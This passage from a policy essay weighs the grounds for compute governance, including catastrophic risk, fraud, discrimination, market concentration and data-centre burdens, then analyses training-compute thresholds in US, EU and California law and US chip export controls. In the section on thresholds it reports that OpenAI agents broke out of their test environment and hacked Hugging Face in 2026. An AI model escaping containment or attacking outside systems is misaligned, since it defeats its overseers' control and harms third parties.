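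This only delays the danger. Puri's tenfold yearly fall in model size comes from general tests, not hacking tests, but if the size needed for hacking falls at anything like that rate, a much smaller model will have the same ability within a year or two. Software companies can use the delay to fix flaws. So the threat of cyberattacks is a reason to require testing and security for frontier models, but only a weak reason to limit who may buy chips.

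### Discrimination

The AI Now Institute, an American research group highly critical of the big technology companies, has documented harms from automated decisions for years. In *Artificial Power*, the institute's survey of the industry, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) point out that today's AI products share many faults with the systems that banks, employers and courts have long used to judge people. The people being judged often don't know that the decision was automated, and can't contest it if they do.

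These systems can be tiny. Suppose a bank trains a simple credit-scoring formula with 100 inputs on the records of a million past loans, going through them 100 times. That takes about 6×10^10 FLOP, which an H100 could perform in a fraction of a second. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is more than a thousand trillion times higher.

Larger models now read job applications too, and a compute threshold could require their developers to test for bias. But the same model may treat applicants fairly at one company and unfairly at another, depending on what the employer asks it to look for. Hardware rules add nothing here, because an auditor has to examine the hiring decisions, and anti-discrimination law already applies to the employer who makes them.

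### Concentration of economic power

Market concentration, by contrast, is closely tied to hardware. In *Computational Power and AI* (2023), Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described how control over chips and cloud computing gives companies control over AI. Nvidia designed the best chips, and programmers had built so much software around CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, that switching to a rival was expensive. Cloud companies often invested in the new AI developers that rented their chips, while developing competing models.

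Ownership has become more concentrated since. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also reports that even OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud providers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more compute. University researchers are outside this loop and often can't check what companies claim about their largest models.

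The economist Piyush Akimitsu thinks this debate focuses on the wrong companies. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of frontier models about 1,150. Advanced chip packaging, where one firm does close to 90% of the work, scores 8,100, and the market for machines that print the finest chips scores 10,000.

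Epoch AI's figures are more consistent with this than they seem. Five companies splitting a 71% share equally would add only about 1,000 points to the index, because none of them dominates the others. But an index of market shares leaves out ties between companies, such as Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and those ties are a large part of AI Now's complaint.

Vipra and Myers West want regulators to bar cloud companies from designing chips or developing AI models, and to make them serve every customer on equal terms. AI Now Institute's *Corporate Power* adds proposals for closer scrutiny of mergers and for rules, set in advance, to stop companies from favouring their own products. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) makes a narrower proposal, that a provider should have to offer equal service and be open about how it routes requests only where evidence shows it has become a gatekeeper.

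All of these measures regulate the hardware business, some of them in advance, but none requires anyone to count FLOP. A compute threshold could help competition by exempting small developers. It could also hurt competition by adding a fixed cost when a small developer tries to become a large one, because companies that are already large can afford that cost more easily.

Google's chips are now serious competition for Nvidia's. Breaking up the cloud companies by banning them from designing chips could weaken that competition, unless Google's chip business thrived as a separate company.

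Increasing competition among chip suppliers also conflicts with compute governance. Governments can control chips partly because so few companies make them and the machines used to produce them. If subsidies created several new makers of lithography machines, buyers would be safer from a monopolist, but regulators would have more companies to watch. Akimitsu thinks antitrust law can't do much about those parts of the supply chain anyway, because they are foreign or state-controlled.

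### Data centres and their neighbours

Data centres make noise, use water and can push up electricity bills. These burdens depend on how much hardware there is, and hardly at all on what it computes. A data centre that streams films affects its neighbours about as much as one that trains a model, if both draw the same power. Rules to limit these burdens should therefore be based on power use, water use and noise.

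Such rules spread quickly in 2026. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026), Tim Bernard, who tracks bills for the environmental justice group Halt the Harm Network, reviews 473 bills from that year's legislatures. About 420 aimed to investigate or reduce problems caused by data centres. Only 11% offered the industry new or larger incentives, compared with 32% in his count a year earlier.

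Far fewer became law. By the end of July, state legislatures had passed 47 bills and Congress had passed none. Of the 47, 16 imposed new rules on data centres and 9 cut existing incentives. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

Voters went further on 3 November 2026, when 10 states had 41 local ballot measures on data centres between them, by a CNBC count repeated in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side that wanted more restriction won all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five communities there banned data centres outright, and four banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects.

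Of the 41 measures, several in Illinois were advisory, and some were about whether to welcome data centres rather than restrict them. Voters in the places that held votes may also have been angrier than people in the rest of the country. But the results fit with earlier ones. Ballotpedia (2026) found that voters had favoured tighter limits in all four local measures decided by mid-August. According to a count in ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger rules.

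An industry spokesman told the Associated Press that communities refusing data centres could miss out on tax revenue or payments from technology companies. That is probably true, but a town can weigh the money against the noise for itself, and both mostly affect the people who vote there.

Ohio's figure of 25 megawatts happens to be close to the power draw of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months. A local power limit still wouldn't limit frontier training, because the developer can build in the next county. That move solves the problem for a town that banned the noise, but it doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe. It also may not protect the town from higher electricity prices, since the data centre may draw on the same grid. States can deal with that by making data centres pay for the power plants and lines they need.

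AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) lists the main local tools, including temporary bans, zoning, noise limits and water supply protections. These tools are literally hardware rules, and they suit the harm well.

### Does concern about catastrophe crowd out the rest?

AI Now objects that the catastrophic case takes attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. In 2023 Vipra and Myers West complained that some were promoting export controls against existential risk "while ignoring near-term harms." Brennan and colleagues criticise a "misplaced focus" on the moral puzzles of "hypothetical worlds", and argue that talk of all-powerful future AI mainly serves the companies that say they are building it. Legislators have limited time, and a government that has passed a law about frontier models may feel that it has dealt with AI and leave systems already in use,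 such as a bank's scoring formula, unchanged.

The word "hypothetical" is less apt now, given what AI agents did during tests in 2026. But the objection can still apply if the danger is real, because a real danger can also take all the attention away from nearer harms. Puri makes a related complaint from the security side, that most concrete AI policy to date has been about compute.

The data-centre bills are evidence against a strict version of the claim. Legislators introduced hundreds of them in the same year that company leaders and governments were debating loss of control, so one nearer harm got plenty of attention. Bernard also notes that dislike of AI products motivates many activists but hardly appears in the state bills. Data centres drew attention more easily because the people affected live near each other and can see the building. AI Now's charge is most convincing for harms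 that are scattered and hard to see, such as a hidden algorithm turning people down for loans.

Supporters of compute controls can answer that the two causes share some tools. For example, a law could require every data centre above 25 megawatts to report its owner, its main tenants, its chips and its use of power and water. From these reports, a safety regulator could find sites capable of frontier training, a competition authority could see who controls compute, and residents could plan for their water supply. The two causes also share some concerns. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of risks from dangerous capabilities to existential threats, includes the concentration of power through compute.

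One bill in Congress, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, already joins the causes. It would halt new AI data centres until Congress adopts AI safety laws and broad labour protections. The bill is more a bargain than a shared tool, because it uses the pause to force action on other matters. A town that would be satisfied with a quieter cooling system would have to wait for Congress to pass the whole package.

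A shared report would still cause arguments over secrecy. Residents want the facts published, and some state bills would limit the non-disclosure agreements that developers sign with officials. But a safety regulator may want to keep the location of valuable chips from thieves and foreign spies. Publishing the power and water figures while keeping the chip inventory confidential would satisfy most people on both sides.

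The reply fails completely for fraud and discrimination, because a register of data centres won't include a fraudster's laptop or a bank's discriminatory formula. If a government has staff for only one new AI office, AI Now is right that some people will lose out.

### Which ground supports which control

The table sets each ground beside the hardware rules that it could support and the rules that would reach the harm more directly.

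| Ground | Does the harm need large compute? | Hardware rules it supports | More direct rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Often, at least at first | In principle all five kinds, if they work | Safety tests, liability |
| Fraud and synthetic media | No | None | Payment checks, removal of fake accounts, policing |
| Cyberattacks | Only for new abilities, and only for a time | Tests and weight security above a threshold | Software repairs, customer checks |
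| Discrimination | No | None | Audits of decisions, disclosure, existing law |
| Concentration of economic power | Yes | Reports on who owns and rents compute | Separation of businesses, equal access, merger control |
| Data-centre burdens | Yes, whatever it computes | Limits on a site's power, water and noise | Charges for grid costs |

Without catastrophic risk as a justification, testing above a compute threshold would still be justified in a reduced form, because cyber harms support tests for hacking skill but not for weapons knowledge or loss of control. Restrictions on chip sales would lose their justification unless a government cited military rivalry as a separate reason. Caps on training would also lose their justification. A town's complaint about noise justifies a limit on the data center, and the developer can comply by putting the same chips somewhere else.

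The nearer harms don't justify tracking and control features in chips either. The criminals in Puri's study could use old chips or an ordinary desktop computer, which would not contain them. An official might still present the features as a way to fight fraud, since fraud is easier to explain to the public than loss of control, but a control has to be justified by a purpose it actually serves.

Reporting duties are the best supported of these rules because there are three separate reasons for them, but each reason calls for different information. A safety regulator needs to know about training runs, a competition authority about ownership and rental contracts, and residents about power and water use. If a government doesn't accept the argument from catastrophic risk, it has no reason to ask a developer how many FLOP a training run took.

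## Checking whether training compute tracks danger

Someone who accepts the argument from catastrophic risk still needs a way to identify the models that might cause a catastrophe. Lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento all chose to count the operations in a training run. This count helps only if models trained with more compute are more capable, and more capable models are more dangerous. The link between capability and danger is plausible for general-purpose models, because a model that gets better at chemistry and programming also gets better at the harmful parts of both. It was fairly safe to assume in 2023 that models trained with more compute were more capable, but that assumption is much less safe now.

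### The thresholds in law

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), describes what the American and European rules required. California's law came later.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Notify the government, report on the security of the weights, share the results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
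| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | Publish safety information, report critical incidents | In force; a bill would lower the threshold |

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk", but the provider can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as its abilities or number of users. The American order had a second, far lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

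SB 53 applies to developers of broadly trained models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that this total includes compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (Goodwin, 2025) explains that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

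California's politicians doubted the compute threshold from the start. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26-operation threshold. The law's text, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need more legislation.

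New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California legislators introduced a bill, AB 1, on 7 December 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *RTFB* (2026), a close reading of the bill, that it would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 FLOP, place outside evaluators inside companies and strengthen enforcement.

A compute threshold only determines which developers a law covers. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. That reporting threshold is a definition of a serious incident, so changing the law's FLOP figure would not have changed the state's conclusion.

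### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler think training compute is the best available way for regulators to decide which general-purpose models to examine more closely, but a poor way to decide what developers must then do. They call it a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm.

Their main evidence is the scaling laws, which link more training compute to lower loss. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on tasks. Better performance creates risk because a more capable model is more useful to someone with bad intentions, and because people rely on it more, so more goes wrong if it fails.

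Compute also has practical advantages over more direct measures. A developer knows before training starts how many chips it has booked and for how long, so it can estimate the total compute. A cloud company can check the total from its own records without seeing the model. Test scores and user numbers don't exist before training, when the developer should already be planning how to protect the weights.

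Training compute also tracks how much money a developer has. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A company that can pay that can also pay for safety tests and a few lawyers, while university groups and small start-ups stay far below the threshold.

Heim and Koessler also argue that a threshold is hard to dodge because, with a given architecture and training method, a developer can get under it only by using less compute, which would produce a weaker model. This argument depends heavily on the architecture and method staying the same.

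### Hooker's case against

The computer scientist Sara Hooker concludes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that existing thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. At the time, she headed a research lab at Cohere, which sells comparatively small models.

Hooker's first complaint is that no government has explained its choice of threshold, including the 10^26 in the American order and the 10^25 in the EU Act. Some harms do grow with scale, since larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but this happens far below either threshold. When Hooker wrote, no released model met the American criterion, so the rule relied on a prediction about what future models would do.

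It also relied on the relationship between training compute and performance, which kept changing. Hooker plotted two years of scores from a public leaderboard and found that the best model with under 13 billion parameters outscored a growing number of large models. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outscored Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

That example overstates the case against compute thresholds a little, because it compares parameters rather than compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND formula (6 × parameters × training tokens), Llama took about 7×10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 3.8×10^24. The better model still took less compute, but only by a factor of about five. Falcon was also seven months older, so the comparison mostly shows that data and methods had improved.

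Hooker also argues that no one can know where to set a compute threshold, because researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. This is true, but it isn't an argument against testing large models, since testing is how a developer finds out about abilities no one predicted. The unpredictability is more of a problem for anyone who assumes that models below the threshold are safe.

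The last complaint is that "FLOP" is too loosely defined to regulate, so companies will exploit the gaps. One gap is arithmetic precision, because a simple count treats all operations as equal, even though chips can perform them at least twice as fast on shorter, less exact numbers. Another is that when a developer builds a new model by continuing to train an old one, the total depends on whether the old model's compute counts.

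Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. They have a point, since both laws mostly used the threshold to trigger reports and tests. But the threshold still has to separate dangerous models from safe ones, and Hooker's evidence that small models are catching up suggests that a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous ones.

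### Capability that the count misses

Reinforcement learning seems to add more capability per operation than further pretraining does. Figures that Kaplan published in December 2026 show nearly the same pretraining loss for three OpenAI models: about 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1, and 0.902 for o3. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that these models scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model when it came out in early 2025, had a much lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. So by this index, OpenAI's biggest pretraining effort of the period produced a weaker model than reinforcement learning on top of a smaller one did.

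OpenAI hasn't published how much compute the reinforcement learning took, so outsiders can't calculate the exact return per FLOP. The timing of progress across the industry is at least consistent with a high return. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Developers turned to reinforcement learning at roughly the same time.

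Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because the later stages usually took about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in any case they knew of. That advice is now outdated, and the EU and California were right to count everything. But counting everything doesn't solve the problem, because it still gives an operation that adds a lot of capability the same weight as one that adds little.

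Using more compute to run a model adds capability without changing its training compute. For example, a hypothetical model that finds a working attack on a piece of software in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of finding at least one in a hundred independent attempts. The attacker can easily tell which attempts worked by checking whether they got in. Repetition helps much less with designing a pathogen, because checking each design takes weeks in a laboratory.

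Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 FLOP without those improvements. The upper end of that range is above California's threshold.

A developer can also use a large model's answers to train a small one, a method called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. One was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters and had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens, using about 3.5×10^24 FLOP. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, one pass through them would take under 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used in Qwen's original training.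 The distilled model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on a well-known mathematics competition.

The student model stays below every general compute threshold in force, however much compute went into training its teacher. A regulator could add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, but then any small model that had learned from a large one would count as a frontier model. That would cover far too many models, because many ordinary small models learn partly from text that larger models wrote.

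### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Suppose some dangerous ability takes T FLOP to train today, and that better methods cut the requirement by a factor of g every year. After t years the same ability takes:

T/g^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take about 2.8×10^24 in two years, which is well below the EU threshold and about a fourteenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Other estimates range from about threefold to well over tenfold a year, and the projection changes greatly depending on which one is used.

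| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 3.7×10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 4.6×10^23 |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |

The higher estimates are probably inflated, because they rest on test scores and newer developers often tune their models to the tests. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a statutory threshold loses most of its original meaning within a legislature's term.

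The formula describes a fixed level of ability, which doesn't always stay equally dangerous. A model that could find the software flaws of 2024 is less of a threat after companies have fixed them, but a model that can help a novice make a pathogen will be about as dangerous in five years unless vaccines and screening improve a good deal. So the decay is worst for the biological risks that best justify a threshold.

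As budgets grow and chips get cheaper, more models exceed the compute threshold each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Kilpatrick Townsend cites an Epoch AI projection of about ten models at or above 10^26 FLOP by 2026.

Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025. That number would have to grow by 42% to 94% a year to reach Kumar and Manning's range, which is plausible. But the leading companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate most of the figures from chips, prices and rumours. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. If the same is true of other companies' models, the counts are also too high.

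Over time, a fixed threshold therefore catches more models that are unremarkable for their day and misses more that have the abilities lawmakers were worried about when they chose the number. Heim and Koessler acknowledge both problems and say it isn't obvious whether a threshold should rise or fall.

### The 2026 test

The 10^26 line was meant to catch the generation of models after those of 2023. That generation has now arrived, and according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were below the line, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less compute than the line allows, even with reinforcement learning included.

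Few people expected this, apparently not even at Anthropic. Willison (2025) recorded the company saying in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's most powerful line of models, gave a guess of about 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos. That guess may still be close, since Kaplan's statement covers only most of the 2026 models and doesn't name the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov guesses that the exceptions are Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5.

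This is a serious but partial problem for SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a single model above the 10^26 line, so Anthropic is covered if Nesov is right about any of those three. But the law requires a safety report only for each new frontier model, which excludes any model below the line, even one of the best in the world. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its new models anyway, but the law couldn't make another company do so for models below the line. A company whose best models all stay below the line has no duties under SB 53.

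Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, describe SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* (2026) as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. Companies disclose how they manage risk, and the state checks their claims. If the definition leaves out some of the most capable models, the state lacks evidence about the models it needs to understand, which defeats much of the law's purpose.

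The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP has held up better, since a model trained with half of 10^26 FLOP used five times that amount. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how much less "considerably less" is, and one well-known model, DeepSeek's R1, already fell below the EU threshold. R1 was built on a model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP to train. Even if reinforcement learning and the other later stages added a quarter to that, the total was less than half of the EU threshold, and R1 came close to the best American reasoning models of its day.

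Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 per H100-hour, $10 billion would pay for about seventy training runs of 10^26 FLOP, but Anthropic plainly isn't training that many such models a quarter. Much of the money goes to serving customers, and some goes to experiments that make the next model cheaper to train.

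Compute still separates the companies that can advance the frontier from those that can't, but a company's total compute is now a better guide to this than the size of any one training run. Some people would therefore base the rules on the company instead of the model.

### Whether international agreements suffer too

The same disclosure led backslashN to worry about treaties that depend on verifying compute. The main example was Plan A, which proposes that countries openly share their advances in training methods. Plan A treats this as safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit those methods, but they may no longer be able to do so.

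Another commenter on the same post, 2001zhaozhao, concludes more narrowly that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumed and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

In his reply, Nesov supposes that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP to train and that the methods of 2026 are about three times as efficient as the ones used to train it. Someone starting now would then still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match its successors. With 10,000 H100s that takes over nine months, and a site of that size draws more than twelve megawatts, so inspectors could reasonably hope to find it.

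They would have little hope if the requirement fell by another factor of ten, which would take about fifteen months at a sixfold yearly gain. A thousand H100s could then complete the 10^25 FLOP in about nine and a half months while drawing a little over a megawatt, which is not unusual for a factory or a university.

But a secret project needs efficient methods as well as chips, and those methods are now trade secrets. Kaplan's figures show what Anthropic can do with 10^26 FLOP, and a less skilled team would need more. An agreement that requires every advance to be published, as Plan A does, would remove this obstacle. An agreement that kept the methods secret would preserve it for a time, though spies and departing employees would gradually leak them. Kaplan's disclosure is therefore a bigger problem for Plan A than for treaties in general, but in either case the inspectors' margin shrinks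 every year.

### Moving the line

The simplest fix is to change the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can do this without a new act of Parliament. In California, SB 1047 would have let a state agency redefine the covered models by regulation, as the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows. An early version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General. According to a committee analysis by the California Assembly, legislators replaced that power with a yearly report containing recommendations to meet opponents' concerns.

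California's Department of Technology must deliver the first of these reports by 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law requires the department to keep its definition aimed at developers who are "themselves at the frontier", as quoted on the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. After Kaplan's disclosure, it is hard to see how a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could still single out those developers.

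AB 1 would not fix this for long. At a sixfold yearly gain, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about fifteen months of progress. If the bill follows the usual calendar and takes effect in January 2028, more than two years will have passed since Newsom signed SB 53. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP when he signed it will by then take about 1.8×10^24, so the new threshold will already be more than five times too high to cover it. An agency that could adjust the threshold every few months would do better, but legislators have a legitimate reason to hesitate, because such an agency could extend its own reach without a vote.

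### Following the frontier

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. It would cover models in a top percentile of those released each year, using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They found it would capture a steady and, for a regulator, manageable 14 to 16 models a year.

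Both versions keep the workload stable, but they cover each year's leading models whether or not those models are dangerous, and they stop covering older models that are as dangerous as before. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help make a weapon, it can still do so after somebody trains one with 10^28.

A rule that defines the frontier by FLOP can also miss a leading developer that trains its models efficiently. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. Under the factor-of-ten rule, the threshold would then rise to 1.5×10^26 FLOP, and most of the Claude models of 2026 would be exempt. The rule would also be hard to apply, because a developer could not tell whether its model was covered without knowing the size of its rivals' training runs, which is secret.

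### Compute as a screen before testing

Heim and Koessler propose using compute only to decide which models to test, and basing the developer's obligations on the test results. They would allow a few precautions, such as securing the weights, to start at the threshold itself, provided the regulator lifts them if the tests find nothing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, likewise recommends combining compute with other measures, and updating thresholds as the technology changes.

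A threshold that triggers only a test can be set lower than one that triggers heavy duties. Lawmakers set the line high for heavy duties because covering a harmless model is expensive, but a needless test wastes only the price of the test. Suppose 300 models a year needed testing at $1 million each. On the American figures used earlier, $300 million is worth spending if it lowers each resident's yearly risk of dying in a catastrophe by about one in eleven million. A screen can therefore be set at 10^25 FLOP or lower, and most of the models it covers can be cleared after a week or two.

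Some duties may no longer depend on a compute threshold. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office announced recommendations for baseline safety standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing at every stage of training and release. Taken literally, these standards would cover even a two-person start-up that adapts an open model, which is far too broad. Sparing small developers is one of the better arguments for keeping a compute threshold somewhere.

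A compute threshold still misses any model below it. The EU's power to designate individual models is the natural supplement. A regulator could use it to impose the same duties on any model below the threshold that scores as well on public tests as models that already have those duties. This would have covered R1, and it would also cover distilled and efficient models without anyone having to work out how they were made.

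The drawback is that a developer would not learn that its model was covered until after training, when thieves might already have the weights or anyone could have downloaded them. A company that keeps its strongest models for its own use also publishes no scores for them, so the regulator would have to rely on what the company chose to tell it.

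## Judging restrictions on chip sales

A compute threshold binds only developers under the jurisdiction of the government that set it. A company in Beijing can ignore California's thresholds, but it will struggle to train a large model if nobody sells it the chips. The United States has restricted chip sales to China on that reasoning since October 2022.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods that sellers may need permission to export. Whether an AI chip is on the list depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, above the main cut-off of 4,800 in place since 2023.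 The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but these are half as long, so its TPP is the same. Hooker's complaint about precision therefore largely doesn't apply to TPP.

A company can still sell a listed chip if it gets a licence, and the likely decision depends on the buyer. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has usually presumed that it will refuse licences for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* put the number of such countries at 22. They include Cuba, Libya and Sudan, but nearly all the argument is about China.

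Whether a chip sale needs a license depends on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are delivered. Otherwise a Chinese company could order through a subsidiary in Singapore. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS had to restate the headquarters rule in May 2026, after other rule changes had left companies unsure.

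The official reason for restricting chip sales is national security. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* gives the usual argument that AI used to plan a retailer's deliveries can also plan an army's, so a promise of civilian use gives little assurance. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a wider aim, which was to "choke off China's access to the future of AI". A control can achieve one of these aims without achieving the other.

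### From October 2022 to early 2026

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts that the first rule covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Its serious flaw was that it restricted a chip only if the chip had both high speed and fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that officials underestimated how far a developer could get with a larger number of weaker chips. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on the H800, one of the slowed-down versions.

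BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023 and extended the licence requirement to companies based in embargoed countries, wherever they operate. A month earlier, Huawei had released a phone whose processor was a generation more advanced than the rules were meant to let China make.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have applied worldwide. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes three tiers of countries: close allies could buy chips freely, most others could expect approval, and countries such as China could expect refusal. The rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also covered the weights of some advanced models. Chip companies and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced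 that it would not enforce the rule.

Policy towards China then loosened. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, and for weaker chips. BIS (2026) attached conditions, including independent testing in the United States and proof that the sale would not take factory capacity away from American buyers.

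This was a large concession. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, estimated that clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were only about 1.5 times as good for training as clusters of H200-class chips. A Chinese lab with access to H200s could therefore match an American Blackwell cluster by spending about 50% more.

### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy. It could train a model on H100s in Malaysia, for example, without breaking any American rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network is not an export.

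The rule that took effect on 19 November closes most of that gap. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has two main parts:

- A supplier needs a licence to send AI chips to any overseas data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in embargoed countries or Macau.
- A supplier needs a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on.

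The second requirement doesn't apply to chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or whose parent company is headquartered there. In exchange, the government gets monthly reports, as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The first requirement doesn't apply to the kind of recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. This exemption may be hard to enforce, because a chip used to rank videos can also be used to train a language model.

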